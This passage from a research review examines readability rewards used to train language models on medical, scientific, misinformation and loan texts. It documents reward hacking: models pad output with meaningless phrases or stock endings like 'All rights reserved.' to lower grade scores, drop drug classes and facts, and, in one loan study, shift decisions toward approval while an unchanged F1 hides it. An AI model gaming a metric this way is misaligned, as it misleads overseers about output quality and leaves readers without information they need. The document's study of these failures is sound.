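BERTScore detects large failures. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model that Wang and Clark fine-tuned on the same abstracts, reached an ARI of 12.5 without reinforcement learning, the same as the best split-reward model. It did so partly by repeating simple, meaningless phrases, and its BERTScore was 0.53. Smaller differences are harder for it to detect. *An In-depth Evaluation of Large Language Models in Sentence Simplification* (2024) compared BERTScore with human ratings of preserved meaning. The correlations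 were 0.65 to 0.73 for an older model whose quality varied widely, but fell to between 0.31 and 0.36 when the collection on which it did worst was excluded. They were negligible for GPT-4, which preserved meaning well. Gemma-2B's rewrites all scored within 0.02 of one another, and BERTScore is least informative when differences are that small.

Another difficulty is that Wang and colleagues compared each rewrite with the paper's significance statement, which explains why the work matters and may omit much of the method and results. A rewrite could lose one of the abstract's findings and still match the statement well. The statements are also hard to read, so an easy text will resemble them less. GPT-4o's rewrites, at an ARI of 8.5, had a BERTScore of 0.59, while the small models' score held steady at 0.64. Wang and Clark take the gap as a sign that their small models retain more of the abstract,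 but some of it must come from GPT-4o simplifying further. For the same reason, the small models' steady score partly reflects how modestly they simplified.

SARI rose slightly, from 39.1 for the baseline to between 39.8 and 40.4. Wang and colleagues interpret this as better simplification, which is hard to accept because Tanprasert and Kauchak showed that SARI changes little when sentences are damaged. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025), on a very similar task, found that SARI was among the measures that agreed least with human judgements of simplicity and accuracy. BERTScore agreed with them much more closely, although automatic and human rankings of the systems still differed.

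### Ten abstracts read by hand

Wang and colleagues also read the rewrites of ten test abstracts, 5 percent of the set. Three came from the biological sciences and one each from seven other fields. The journal version, Wang, Clark and colleagues (2025), explains the procedure. Three of the authors, a librarian, a computational linguist and an information scientist, rated each text as good, acceptable or poor on three points:

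- Language quality. A text with a grammatical error was poor.
- Completeness, meaning coverage of the context, purpose, main findings and conclusions. An acceptable text covered at least three of these and could break off early.
- Faithfulness. A text with a false claim was poor. If the raters could not confirm a claim after 15 minutes of searching, the text was acceptable.

They found no invented facts in the ten rewrites, but that is a small sample. A model that made factual errors in a quarter of its rewrites would still produce ten without errors about 6 percent of the time. The raters settled disagreements by discussion and did not record how often they disagreed, which they later acknowledged as a weakness. When they checked over-trained checkpoints less rigorously, they did find invented content, usually in short or overly cautious sentences.

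Under the rating scale, a fluent text that ended in a stock phrase such as "All rights reserved." was acceptable, on the grounds that such endings have little effect on readability. That is fair for human readers, who can skip the phrase, but those three words can account for nearly a grade of the improvement in ARI, about a third of the best model's gain over the baseline. Wang and colleagues do not report the ARI of the rewrites without these phrases, so some of the gain may not reflect simpler text.

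One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to judge faithfulness. An abstract says that zinc ions at high concentrations bind to a second site and inhibit "the outward movement of the voltage sensor of Hv1". The rewrite says that at high levels zinc "prevents the channel's parts from moving". This is far easier to read, but it changes "inhibits" to "prevents", refers to the channel's parts instead of the voltage sensor, and omits the direction of movement. Without a specialist, the raters could not tell whether dropping "outward" made the sentence wrong, and they decided to accept such cases if the general meaning survived. A careful human editor might have made the same cuts. The experiment has no equally easy text from a sound supervised model for comparison, so it does not show whether the reward led to more of them.

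## Answers to patients' questions trained towards a sixth-grade level

In *RephQA*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained three small language models to answer patients' questions with as little medical vocabulary as possible and at a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 6, the level usually recommended for patient leaflets. Ten rewrites read by hand give little evidence of how often a trained model drops content, but *RephQA* tested content on 533 answers per model by having a second model answer a question using each one.

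### The questions

The 533 test questions come with reference answers from 27 public health websites. They cover 13 topics, including diabetes, HIV, smoking and sleep, and specialists in nursing and public health reviewed them. Typical examples are "Is vaping actually bad for you?" and "What are the types of diabetes?" Qiu and colleagues sort the questions into four types. Going by their reported percentages, there are 159 requests for advice, 169 for facts, 67 for definitions and 138 for reasons.

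Training used 36,060 more questions. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote them from passages on 55 health sites, and specialists checked them. This set contains only questions, so a program can score a draft answer for readability but has no reference answer to compare it with.

### Testing an answer with a second model

Qiu and colleagues call their content measure accuracy. They built it in four steps:

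1. One model, the proposer, turns a question and its reference answer into a multiple-choice question. Each wrong option has to be plausible, and it must be either false or true but absent from the reference answer.
2. Another model, the critic, tries to answer the multiple-choice question from the reference answer alone. It should succeed.
3. The critic tries again with an irrelevant text in place of the reference answer. It should fail. If it succeeds, it is relying on prior knowledge or on a clue in the wording.
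4. When a question fails either check, the proposer gets feedback and writes a new one.

To score a trained model, the critic reads that model's answer in place of the reference answer. It is told to use only that text and to reply "I do not know" if the text does not contain the solution. Accuracy is the share of the 533 questions that the critic answers correctly. This measures informativeness more than truth, because an answer that omits the tested fact scores the same as one that gets it wrong.

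### What the test can miss

Each answer is tested on only one question, so it can omit every other fact without penalty. Simplified medical text often loses much more than one fact. In *InfoLossQA*, Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024) asked linguists to record, as question-answer pairs, what was deleted or made vague in 104 simplified abstracts of medical studies. The linguists wrote 1,000 pairs, nearly ten per abstract.

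The critic can also fill gaps that a patient could not. The check with an irrelevant text removes questions that the critic can answer without help, but not those that need only a hint. If an answer mentions "a common pill that slows how your liver makes cholesterol", a model choosing among four options will probably pick "statins", although the answer never gives the patient that word. More generally, Trienes and colleagues found that models struggled to identify information loss reliably and did not apply the same standards as people.

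The test can also mark down an accurate answer for differing from the reference. A wrong option may be true but absent from the reference answer, so a good answer that includes that fact can lead the critic to choose that option.

The test in *RephQA* measures what is lost in simplification but misses most of the benefit to people, because the model taking it reads jargon easily. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), a randomised study of 4,563 people, participants answered 44.3 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly with the original texts and 48.2 percent with simplified ones. The gain was clearest for biomedical research texts.

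### A reward with three penalties

The reward is

reward = −(a × |grade − 6| + b × share of medical terms + c × trivial-answer flag)

with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 50. The best possible reward is 0. The grade is the Flesch-Kincaid grade. The share of medical terms is the percentage of the text that appears on a word list from Harvard's online medical dictionary, after public health experts had removed some entries. The flag is 1 if a model judges the answer to be useless and 0 otherwise.

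Like the bell curve in the news study, the grade penalty has a target, but it grows by the same amount with each grade away from that target. Moving from grade 12 to 11 reduces the penalty as much as moving from 7 to 6, so the incentive does not fade when the model starts far from the target. An answer at grade 4 is penalised as much as one at grade 8.

The flag is necessary because a refusal can score almost perfectly on the rest of the reward. The judging model's instructions include "I do not have enough information" among the useless answers. That sentence has 10 syllables in 6 words, which gives a grade of 6.4, and it contains no medical terms. Without the flag, it would earn −0.4, while an answer at grade 7 with 3 percent medical terms would earn −4. With the flag, the refusal earns −50.4.

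The flag only catches answers with no useful content, so an answer that gives one of five facts still passes. Nothing else in the formula measures content. An earlier version of the paper describes accuracy as part of the reward, but the formula in the full version has no accuracy term.

The medical-term penalty is large compared with the grade penalty. If the share of medical terms enters the formula in percentage points, as in the results tables, each point is penalised as much as a whole grade of distance from the target. One medical term in a 50-word answer is 2 percent of the text, so removing it reduces the penalty as much as moving the answer two grades closer to the target.

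### Penalising individual words

GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Qiu and colleagues also tried a variant, token-adapted GRPO, that concentrates the medical-term penalty on the medical terms themselves. Each token's reward is

(token's weight ÷ average weight in the answer) × reward for the whole answer

where the weight is 3 for tokens in medical terms and 1 for all others. The program then turns these rewards into advantages as standard GRPO does. The grade penalty still applies equally to every token.

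The table shows an example with a group of four 100-token drafts in which each medical term is one token. The reward consists only of the medical-term penalty, so the drafts' rewards are −2, −3, −5 and −6.

| Medical terms in the draft | Standard GRPO, every token | Word-level variant, ordinary tokens | Word-level variant, medical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.3 | +1.3 | −1.1 |
| 3 | +0.6 | +0.7 | −2.8 |
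| 5 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −6.1 |
| 6 | −1.3 | −0.9 | −7.6 |

Standard GRPO makes the whole of the best draft more probable, including its two medical terms. The word-level variant makes medical terms less probable in every draft, whether they are jargon with a plain equivalent or terms the patient needs, such as the name of a prescribed drug.

### Results for three models

The three models each have seven or eight billion parameters. LLaMA 3.1-8B is from Meta, Qwen2.5-7B is from Alibaba, and BioMistral-7B is a general model with extra training on medical text. Qiu and colleagues compared four versions of each:

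- the original model;
- the same model with an instruction to use simple terms at a fifth-grade level;
- the model after standard GRPO;
- the model after word-level GRPO.

They report results by question type, and the table averages them over all 533 questions.

| Model | Version | Grade | Medical terms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | Original | 8.4 | 5.1% | 75.6% |
| | Instructed | 6.0 | 3.5% | 77.7% |
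| | Standard GRPO | 5.6 | 3.7% | 74.1% |
| | Word-level GRPO | 5.8 | 1.9% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 9.1 | 4.3% | 84.6% |
| | Instructed | 4.4 | 3.1% | 74.1% |
| | Standard GRPO | 5.8 | 2.4% | 79.2% |
| | Word-level GRPO | 5.4 | 1.0% | 79.5% |
| BioMistral-7B | Original | 9.8 | 4.9% | 72.0% |
| | Instructed | 6.5 | 4.6% | 75.4% |
| | Standard GRPO | 4.6 | 2.1% | 73.4% |
| | Word-level GRPO | 4.7 | 1.0% | 69.4% |

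Qiu and colleagues report that word-level GRPO cut the reading grade by 41.4 percent and medical terms by 73.3 percent on average, compared with the original models. Without training, the instruction alone lowered the grade by 38 percent but medical terms by only 22 percent, so the main effect of training was to reduce medical terms further.

Accuracy fell in all three models after word-level GRPO, by 4.5 points for LLaMA, 5.1 for Qwen and 2.6 for BioMistral. The first version of the paper described accuracy as maintained. The full version reports the same results but describes accuracy as often declining, which fits them better.

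The next table shows accuracy for each question type, before and after word-level GRPO.

| Question type | LLaMA 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | BioMistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 72.3% → 64.8% | 85.5% → 75.5% | 67.9% → 69.8% |
| Fact | 71.6% → 68.0% | 79.3% → 76.3% | 66.9% → 62.1% |
| Definition | 91.0% → 85.1% | 92.5% → 91.0% | 86.6% → 82.1% |
| Reason | 76.8% → 75.4% | 86.2% → 82.6% | 76.1% → 71.7% |

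Scores on advice questions fell the most, by 5.2 points on average, although BioMistral improved slightly on them. Good advice often includes several options, and an answer that keeps only one can easily omit the one being tested. Qiu and colleagues also highlight fact questions. Scores on these fell more than scores on definitions and reasons after standard GRPO, but after word-level GRPO they fell by 3.7 points, about the same as definitions. There are only 67 definition questions, so each one changes the definition score by 1.5 points.

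The LLaMA results give the clearest evidence that training reduced accuracy beyond the effect of simplification itself. The instructed model and the word-level GRPO model wrote at nearly the same grade, 6.0 and 5.8, but the instructed model's accuracy was 6.6 points higher. If the two scores are independent, that difference has a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Word-level GRPO did reduce medical terms from 3.5 to 1.9 percent. Standard GRPO had a worse trade-off, lowering the grade by 0.4 and accuracy by 3.6 points compared with the instruction, while slightly increasing medical terms.

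For LLaMA and BioMistral, the instruction lowered the reading level by two to three grades and raised accuracy slightly, so answers can be simpler without being less accurate on this test. All three models wrote text that was harder to read when told to reason step by step before answering than when given the plain instruction, with no consistent change in accuracy.

### The cholesterol answer

Qiu and colleagues describe two cases in which word-level GRPO made an answer easier to read but removed key facts. In the answer about alcohol use disorder, craving is the only salient term that remains. For high cholesterol, the original model listed statins, bile-acid sequestrants, fibrates, niacin and PCSK9 inhibitors, whereas the trained model names statins and merges the other classes into one sentence that doesn't distinguish them.

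Information about statins may be enough for many patients. But a patient who can't tolerate statins, or who has just been prescribed a fibrate, needs the part that the trained model merged.

An invented pair of answers shows how the reward leads to this. Suppose both begin with the same five sentences, which total 45 words and 63 syllables and include no medical terms. The sixth sentence is one of these:

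- "Drugs for it include statins, bile acid sequestrants, fibrates, niacin and PCSK9 inhibitors."
- "Most people take statins, but there are other drugs that can help."

The table shows scores for both answers, assuming the word list includes all five drug classes, each class counts as one term, and PCSK9 counts as one syllable.

| Sixth sentence | Grade | Grade penalty | Medical terms | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
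| Lists five classes | 5.9 | 0.1 | 8.6% | −8.7 |
| Names only statins | 4.3 | 1.7 | 1.8% | −3.5 |

The full list brings the answer almost exactly to sixth grade, and the vague version is well below the target. The full list would score better on the grade penalty alone, but the medical-term penalty puts the vague version far ahead. In this example, the full list would earn the higher reward only if b were below about 0.24.

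The accuracy test asks one question about the answer, and that question determines whether the test detects the loss. The vague answer may pass if the question is which class of drug doctors usually try first, but it should fail if the correct option is fibrates.

The same penalty probably explains why BioMistral ended up below the target grade. Its instructed version averaged grade 6.5 with 4.6 percent medical terms, a total penalty of about 5.1. After standard GRPO, it averaged grade 4.6 with 2.1 percent, a penalty of about 3.5. The total fell even though the model moved further from grade 6, because using fewer medical terms reduced the penalty by more than the extra distance increased it. A target grade in the reward does not keep the model at that grade if another part of the reward still favours simpler text.

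### When the instruction overshoots

In Qwen, unlike the other two models, reinforcement learning kept more content than the instruction did. On advice questions, accuracy was 75.5 percent after word-level GRPO and 69.8 percent with the instruction alone. The difference is nine questions out of 159, which could be chance. Over all 533 questions, the critic gave 56 fewer correct answers than with the original model when Qwen followed the instruction, and 27 fewer after word-level GRPO. That gap of 29 is a little more than two standard deviations.

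The likely reason is that Qwen simplified too much when instructed. Its answers averaged grade 4.4 overall and 3.6 on advice questions. The reward penalises every grade below 6, and the trained Qwen models stopped at 5.4 and 5.8. LLaMA's instructed answers already averaged almost exactly grade 6, so the reward had no excess simplification to correct, and training only lost content. A reward centred on a moderate grade can therefore lose less content than an instruction that simplifies too much, but it helps little when the instruction already produces the right grade.

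The instruction complicates the comparison in two ways. It specified fifth grade, which Qiu and colleagues equate with a score of 6, so a model that followed it literally would aim a grade too low. It also specified answers of about 63 tokens, while the drafts in training could run to 256. If the trained Qwen models wrote longer answers, they had more room to include the tested fact. The results tables omit answer lengths, so the effects of grade and length can't be separated.

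Larger Qwen models followed a similar pattern when given the same instruction.

| Instructed model | Grade | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.4 | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.8 | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.7 | 74.9% |

The 14-billion-parameter model wrote closest to grade 6 and had the highest accuracy, ahead of models two and five times its size. The 32-billion-parameter model wrote the easiest text of all 25 models in the benchmark but was less accurate than the smallest Qwen. Easy text does not always reduce accuracy this much. With the same instruction, OpenAI's o4-mini averaged grade 3.8 and was 83.7 percent accurate, nearly the same as the original Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote at grade 9.1. A more capable model can fit the tested fact into very simple sentences.

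Models often write answers that are easier than the target level. When told to write at a fifth-grade level, 15 of the 25 models scored below grade 6 on all four question types. Qiu and colleagues also asked four models to write at four levels from fifth grade to college. The models adjusted in the right direction, but their answers were consistently easier than requested, and the gap grew at higher levels.

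Models may also simplify their answers without being told to. *MIRA* (2026), a bilingual benchmark of medical answers, found that models gave less complete and less actionable answers when a question contained signs of low health literacy. Some of the content loss attributed to readability training could therefore occur in any model that adapts to its reader.

Setting only an upper limit allows the same overshoot. In *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs*, Kafle, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a diabetes question-answering system on GPT-4o mini with a ceiling of grade 6. It gives the model passages from trusted health sources and about 30 plain substitutes for clinical terms, such as "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction". If an answer scores above 6, a program checks whether long sentences or long words are the main cause and sends the model instructions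 for revising it, for up to three attempts.

Across 30 general questions, the answers averaged grade 4.27, and 29 met the sixth-grade ceiling. GPT-4o mini averaged a similar 4.4 in the *RephQA* benchmark. The diabetes answers averaged 7.08 without the simplifying prompt, so the system lowered them by nearly three grades when about one would have brought the average to 6. The program never tells the model to restore detail when an answer scores 3. Kafle and colleagues measured readability and asked ten people to rate the answers for ease, trust and satisfaction, but none of these measures would show whether an answer had left out a drug class.

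## Rewards that stop at "easy enough" or penalise lost meaning and length

The diabetes system applied its grade 6 ceiling to each answer after the model had written it. A training reward based on a readability formula can include a similar limit, so that making a text easier than necessary earns little or nothing. Other rewards based on such a formula keep rising as the text gets easier but deduct points for lost meaning or length.

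### A peak, a band and a threshold

The bell-curve reward for news summaries has one best score. A band reward is nearly flat across a range of scores. Song, Anik and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking at the Right Level*, used this one:

reward = S((FRE − L) / s) − S((FRE − R) / s)

S is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. L and R are the two ends of the band, and s sets how gradually the reward changes near them. A threshold reward is simpler, giving 1 to text on the right side of a cutoff and 0 to all other text.

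The table compares the three rewards for very easy text. The bell curve centres on 90, the band runs from 80 to 100 with s set to an invented value of 2, and the threshold is 80.

| FRE | Bell curve | Band | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 75 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 85 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 1 |

Raising FRE from 85 to 90 adds 0.12 to the reward on the bell curve, 0.06 in the band and nothing with the threshold. A smaller gain leaves the model freer to keep exact words. At 10 words per sentence, a 30-word summary can have at least three more syllables at an FRE of 80 than at 90, which is enough to keep "cholesterol" instead of "fat".

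GRPO can undo part of this benefit because it gives full-sized advantages to drafts inside the band even when their rewards barely differ. With a threshold reward, drafts that all pass score the same, so their advantages are zero and the pressure towards easier text stops.

The sign of the formula also matters. The printed reward for *RAG-RLRC-LaySum*, a system that writes lay summaries of biomedical papers, has the form 1 − exp(...), which is lowest at the target score and grows as the summary moves away from it. This is probably a misprint for the bell curve. *RAG-RLRC-LaySum at BioLaySumm* (2024) reports readability scores 20 percent better than those of a plain Gemini model, but this does not confirm the misprint, because the formula as printed could also reward text that is much easier than the target. A later entry in the same competition, *Team XSZ at BioLaySumm2025* (Xu, Shen and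 colleagues, 2025), combined readability formulas with measures of factuality and relevance in one reward.

### A band for replies to health misinformation

Song and colleagues trained three small models to reply to false health claims on Reddit, mostly about COVID-19. Each reply had to suit a reader with low, medium or high health literacy, which meant an FRE score of 80 to 100, 60 to 79 or 0 to 59 respectively. The system first retrieves passages from health agencies and research articles and keeps only those in the requested band, so some of the replies' readability comes from the choice of sources.

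The band reward makes up half of the total. The other half is a rating from 1 to 5 by GPT-4o mini, which plays a reader at the requested level and judges how clear and helpful the reply is.

The next table shows each model's results with retrieval alone and after GRPO. Distance is the average number of FRE points by which replies missed the band. Accuracy is the share of replies whose facts GPT-4o mini judged correct.

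| Model | Band | Distance, retrieval only | Distance, GRPO | Accurate, retrieval only | Accurate, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 80 to 100 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 89% | 89% |
| | 60 to 79 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 88% | 90% |
| | 0 to 59 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 90% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80 to 100 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 79% | 84% |
| | 60 to 79 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 92% | 94% |
| | 0 to 59 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91% | 92% |
| LLaMA 3.2-1B | 80 to 100 | 16.9 | 2.1 | 63% | 61% |
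| | 60 to 79 | 9.6 | 1.9 | 71% | 75% |
| | 0 to 59 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 63% | 76% |

Accuracy fell in only one of the nine rows, by two points, or about two replies in a test set of about 88 posts. The same row shows the largest improvement in readability, with the smallest model moving from 17 points outside the easy band to 2 points outside it.

However, the accuracy measure cannot detect missing content, and Song and colleagues did not measure how much of the retrieved evidence a reply conveyed. They also fine-tuned the models on example replies before GRPO and do not report results for that intermediate stage, so their comparison cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

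The two larger models had little to gain from the readability reward because retrieval alone already brought them close to the bands. GRPO even moved Qwen further from its two easier bands, although Song and colleagues describe GRPO's results as the best on every measure.

The simulated reader's rating hardly changed either. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.75 for LLaMA 3.1-8B with a plain prompt and 0.74 after GRPO. Ratings of the trained model's high-literacy replies had a variance of 0.00. If the drafts in training received equally uniform ratings, the rating, which made up half of the reward, had almost no influence on what the model learned.

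Politeness did change, although it was not a separate part of the reward. A classifier's politeness score for LLaMA 3.1-8B rose from 0.60 with retrieval alone to 0.84. Two experts who read 50 of its high-literacy replies found that many began with phrases such as "Thank you for sharing". The simulated reader may have preferred such openings, which would make them a milder version of the stock phrases that appeared in the scientific abstracts.

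### A threshold for loan explanations

Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, trained a model to decide mortgage applications and explain each decision. The explanation goes either to a loan officer or to the applicant. They started from Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, and trained it in three stages:

1. Supervised training on 30,000 applications, with decisions and explanations written by GPT-5.
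2. GRPO on 15,000 applications, with a reward of 1 for a decision that matches the lender's and 0 otherwise. This stage changes only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter.
3. GRPO on 1,000 applications for the tone of the applicant's letter. This stage trains a second adapter and freezes the first.

The reward in the third stage is

reward = (1 if the Flesch-Kincaid grade is 8 or lower, otherwise 0) + min(1, 4 × share of tokens in politeness markers)

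The reward does not increase for letters easier than grade 8, yet the letters ended up well below that grade.

| Stage | Average grade | Standard deviation | Letters at grade 8 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.9 | 2.1 | about 70% |
| After training on decisions | 9.4 | 1.2 | about 12% |
| After training on tone | 6.0 | 1.1 | about 97% |

The last column is an estimate that assumes the grades follow a normal curve. It may explain why the model went two grades below the grade 8 threshold. Letters vary, so a model whose letters average exactly grade 8 fails half the time. With a standard deviation of 1.1, an average of grade 7 passes about 82 percent of the time and an average of grade 6 about 97 percent. Going down to grade 5 would add less than three points. A threshold reward therefore produces a safety margin, which is wider when the model's output varies more. The politeness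 reward probably also lowered the grade, since most politeness markers are short words.

The threshold also had much less effect on training once most letters passed. Cheng and colleagues tried two group sizes. With the smaller, eight drafts per application, about four in five groups would consist entirely of passing drafts by the end. The model learns nothing more about readability from those groups.

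### Easier letters and more approvals

Cheng and colleagues froze the first adapter so that tone training would not change the decisions. They conclude that predictive performance stayed essentially the same. For the applicant's letters, the F1 score was 0.893 before and after tone training. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's approvals that the lender also approved) with recall (the share of the lender's approvals that the model also approved).

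The two parts of F1 moved a long way in opposite directions. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

| Applicant's letters | Before tone training | After tone training |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Accuracy | 0.840 | 0.825 |
| Precision | 0.898 | 0.830 |
| Recall | 0.889 | 0.967 |
| Lender's denials that the model also denied | about 69% | about 39% |

After tone training, the model approved most of the applications that the lender had denied. This is hard to see from F1 because about three-quarters of the applications were approvals, so a model that approved everyone would score about 0.86. When the model wrote for loan officers, the share of denials it caught barely changed.

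Freezing the first adapter did not keep the decision fixed, because the model writes its explanation first and bases the decision on it. The second adapter changes the explanation and is also active while the model writes the decision. The model may be more likely to approve after writing a friendly, simple letter. Approval letters may also earn a higher tone reward than denials, which have to list reasons such as a high debt-to-income ratio. GRPO would then make whole drafts that end in approval more likely.

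This is a serious loss of content, because the decision is the most important fact in the letter. Online workers preferred the final model's letter to the original model's in 78 percent of 536 comparisons and rated it clearer and more useful. These ratings could not isolate the loss, because Cheng and colleagues did not ask anyone to compare letters from before and after tone training. They also did not check whether the letters still gave the main reasons for a denial.

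### Penalties for lost meaning and length

A third approach leaves the readability reward without a ceiling and subtracts points when a text changes too much. Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026), in *RLDE*, tested it on essays by learners and native speakers of English. Their system revises an essay through small edits:

1. A fixed rule selects the paragraph that most needs work, based on its density of grammar errors and how far its FRE falls short of 65.
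2. For each sentence in turn, a small network chooses one of four actions: leave the sentence alone, insert words, delete words or replace words.
3. A second network chooses where to edit. It can select at most five tokens.
4. For an insertion or replacement, BART-base, an older language model, supplies the new words.

Only the network in step 2 learns from the reward, through PPO. The system can make up to five edits in a paragraph and can select a paragraph three times per essay. After each edit, the reward is

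0.40 × readability gain + 0.35 × fluency gain + 0.25 × grammar gain − 2.0 × max(0, 0.85 − similarity) − 1.5 × max(0, 0.80 − length ratio)

Readability is the Flesch Reading Ease (FRE) score. Fluency improves when the text becomes more probable according to GPT-2, an older language model, and a rule-based checker scores the grammar. To measure similarity, a model called Sentence-BERT turns the paragraph before and after the edit into two vectors of 384 numbers each. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. The length ratio is the new length divided by the old one. The similarity and length penalties are each zero until the value falls below its threshold.

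The average FRE of 1,000 test paragraphs rose from 49.8 to 59.4, and similarity to the original text was 0.93. Parkar and colleagues then removed parts of the reward one at a time. The grammar score in the table measures how closely the system's corrections match those of human editors.

| Version of the reward | Gain in FRE | Similarity to the original | Length kept | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
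| Full reward | 10.1 | 0.93 | 97% | 49.3 |
| No readability reward | 2.4 | 0.95 | | 48.1 |
| No grammar reward | 11.2 | 0.88 | | 29.4 |
| No similarity penalty | 14.2 | 0.62 | 55% | 21.2 |

Editing alone reduced similarity much less than optimising the score without a limit. Editing with no readability reward lowered similarity from 1.00 to 0.95. Adding the readability reward, with the penalties in place, lowered it only to 0.93 and accounted for most of the gain in FRE. Removing the similarity penalty added another 4.1 points of FRE, but similarity fell to 0.62 and almost half the text was deleted. About 70 percent of the available readability gain therefore came without much deletion.

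### What the penalties can miss

The 0.93 is a cosine similarity, so it does not mean the essays kept 93 percent of their facts. The penalty also uses the same kind of comparison, so a model trained with the penalty should score well on it. The length and grammar scores are better evidence that the penalty helped, because they do not depend on Sentence-BERT.

Three specialists rated 200 of the paragraphs without knowing which system had edited each one, and their ratings ranked the systems differently from the similarity score.

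| System | FRE | Similarity | Judges' rating for meaning (out of 5) | Unnecessary edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECToR, a grammar corrector | 51.2 | 0.96 | 4.8 | 18.5% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 59.8 | 0.95 | 4.5 | 22.1% |
| RLDE | 59.4 | 0.93 | 4.9 | 12.4% |

RLDE has the lowest similarity of the three and the highest rating for meaning. A 2023 version of GPT-4 matched RLDE's FRE without any training on the formula. The judges did not see essays from the version without the penalty, so their ratings are not direct evidence of what the penalty prevented.

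Sentence-BERT summarises a whole paragraph, so small changes that matter to the meaning may hardly affect its result. One of Parkar and colleagues' examples ends up as "However, the authors did not provide sufficient data to prove their points." Deleting "sufficient" would raise that sentence's FRE from 60.7 to 72.6, but it would also turn a complaint about too little data into a claim that there was none. Deleting "not" would reverse the meaning, but the formula doesn't reward this, because losing such a short word lowers the FRE by about 3.5 points.

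The penalties also compare each version only with the one just before it, so they can miss gradual losses. An average paragraph in the test essays has about 65 tokens and between three and four sentences. If the system deletes five tokens from each of three sentences, the paragraph shrinks to 60, 55 and then 50 tokens, or 77 percent of its original length. That is below the 80 percent threshold, but the length penalty never applies because no single edit removed more than about 9 percent. If the system selected the same paragraph twice more and deleted 15 tokens each time, 20 tokens would remain, still without a length penalty.

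This may explain why the text lost almost half its length when Parkar and colleagues removed the similarity penalty, if they kept the length penalty. The similarity penalty has the same weakness in principle. Two edits that each leave a similarity of 0.85 to the previous version could together leave a similarity to the original as low as 0.45. The measured average was 0.93, so such a large drop was not typical, but comparing every version with the original would rule it out.

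### The charge against an earlier system

Parkar and colleagues present their penalties as a fix for "catastrophic deletion", in which a model erases text to raise its readability score. Their example is the system in *Controllable Text Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yanamoto, Ikawa and colleagues, 2022), which they describe as unsupervised and using SARI. They say that such systems inflate FRE by deleting words.

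For their 2022 system, Yanamoto and colleagues first trained a model on pairs of original and simplified sentences from Newsela, with a requested school grade for each. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that was largest when the output's estimated grade matched the requested one. A language model trained on Newsela's grade labels estimated the grade, without using FRE. They used SARI only to choose which saved copy of the model to keep.

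Even with a target in the reward, the outputs lost some meaning. Five online workers rated 100 outputs for each model on a four-point scale.

| Model | Meaning | Average estimated grade | Average gap from the requested grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requested grade | 2.54 | 5.48 | 1.74 |
| Requested grade, examples only | 2.32 | 5.07 | 1.15 |
| Requested grade, reinforcement learning | 2.08 | 4.73 | 0.98 |
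| Human references | | 4.84 | 1.01 |

Training on examples with a requested grade lowered the meaning rating by 0.22, and reinforcement learning lowered it by another 0.24. The second drop was statistically significant, but grammar ratings did not fall, so the training had not collapsed. Part of that drop comes from simplification, because the outputs were also about a third of a grade easier. As with the news summaries, the text became easier at every requested level, including grade 8, where the model's output was already slightly too easy.

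Yanamoto and colleagues acknowledge that their model shortens sentences by removing content. In one example, a sentence about coal, oil and gas producing greenhouse gases that heat the planet and change the climate became "The burning of oil and gas makes the Earth warm." But in 70 percent of the human simplifications that the model learned from, the editor dropped more than a quarter of the original words, and in 44 percent more than half. Much of the model's deletion therefore came from imitating editors. The term "catastrophic deletion" describes what happened when Parkar and colleagues removed their own penalty much better than it describes the 2022 results.

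### Multiplying the parts of the reward

Researchers had tried to make lost content cancel a readability gain before either of these systems. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *Keep it Simple*, trained GPT-2 to simplify news paragraphs without any example simplifications. Their reward is a product:

reward = simplicity × fluency × content × guardrails

Every part of the reward lies between 0 and 1. The simplicity part multiplies a score for word frequency by a score for Flesch-Kincaid grade. The target drop is 3.1 grades for an original paragraph at grade 10, 1.1 at grade 6 and 0.1 below grade 4. Laban and colleagues took these targets from the work of Newsela's editors. They describe the grade score as a ramp that peaks at the target, although their printed pseudo-code, taken literally, gives full marks to an unchanged paragraph.

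A second model measures how much of the original's content the simplified version keeps. The program blanks out all the words of the original except very common ones such as "the", about 40 percent of the text, and the second model tries to fill them in after reading the simplified version. More correct words indicate that more content has survived.

Each of the two guardrails equals 1 or 0, and if either is 0, the whole reward is 0. One is 0 if the new paragraph is less than 60 percent or more than 150 percent of the original's length. The other is 0 if the new paragraph contains a name, number or similar item that the original does not.

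Two invented drafts show how multiplication differs from addition.

| Draft | Simplicity | Fluency | Content | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.32 |

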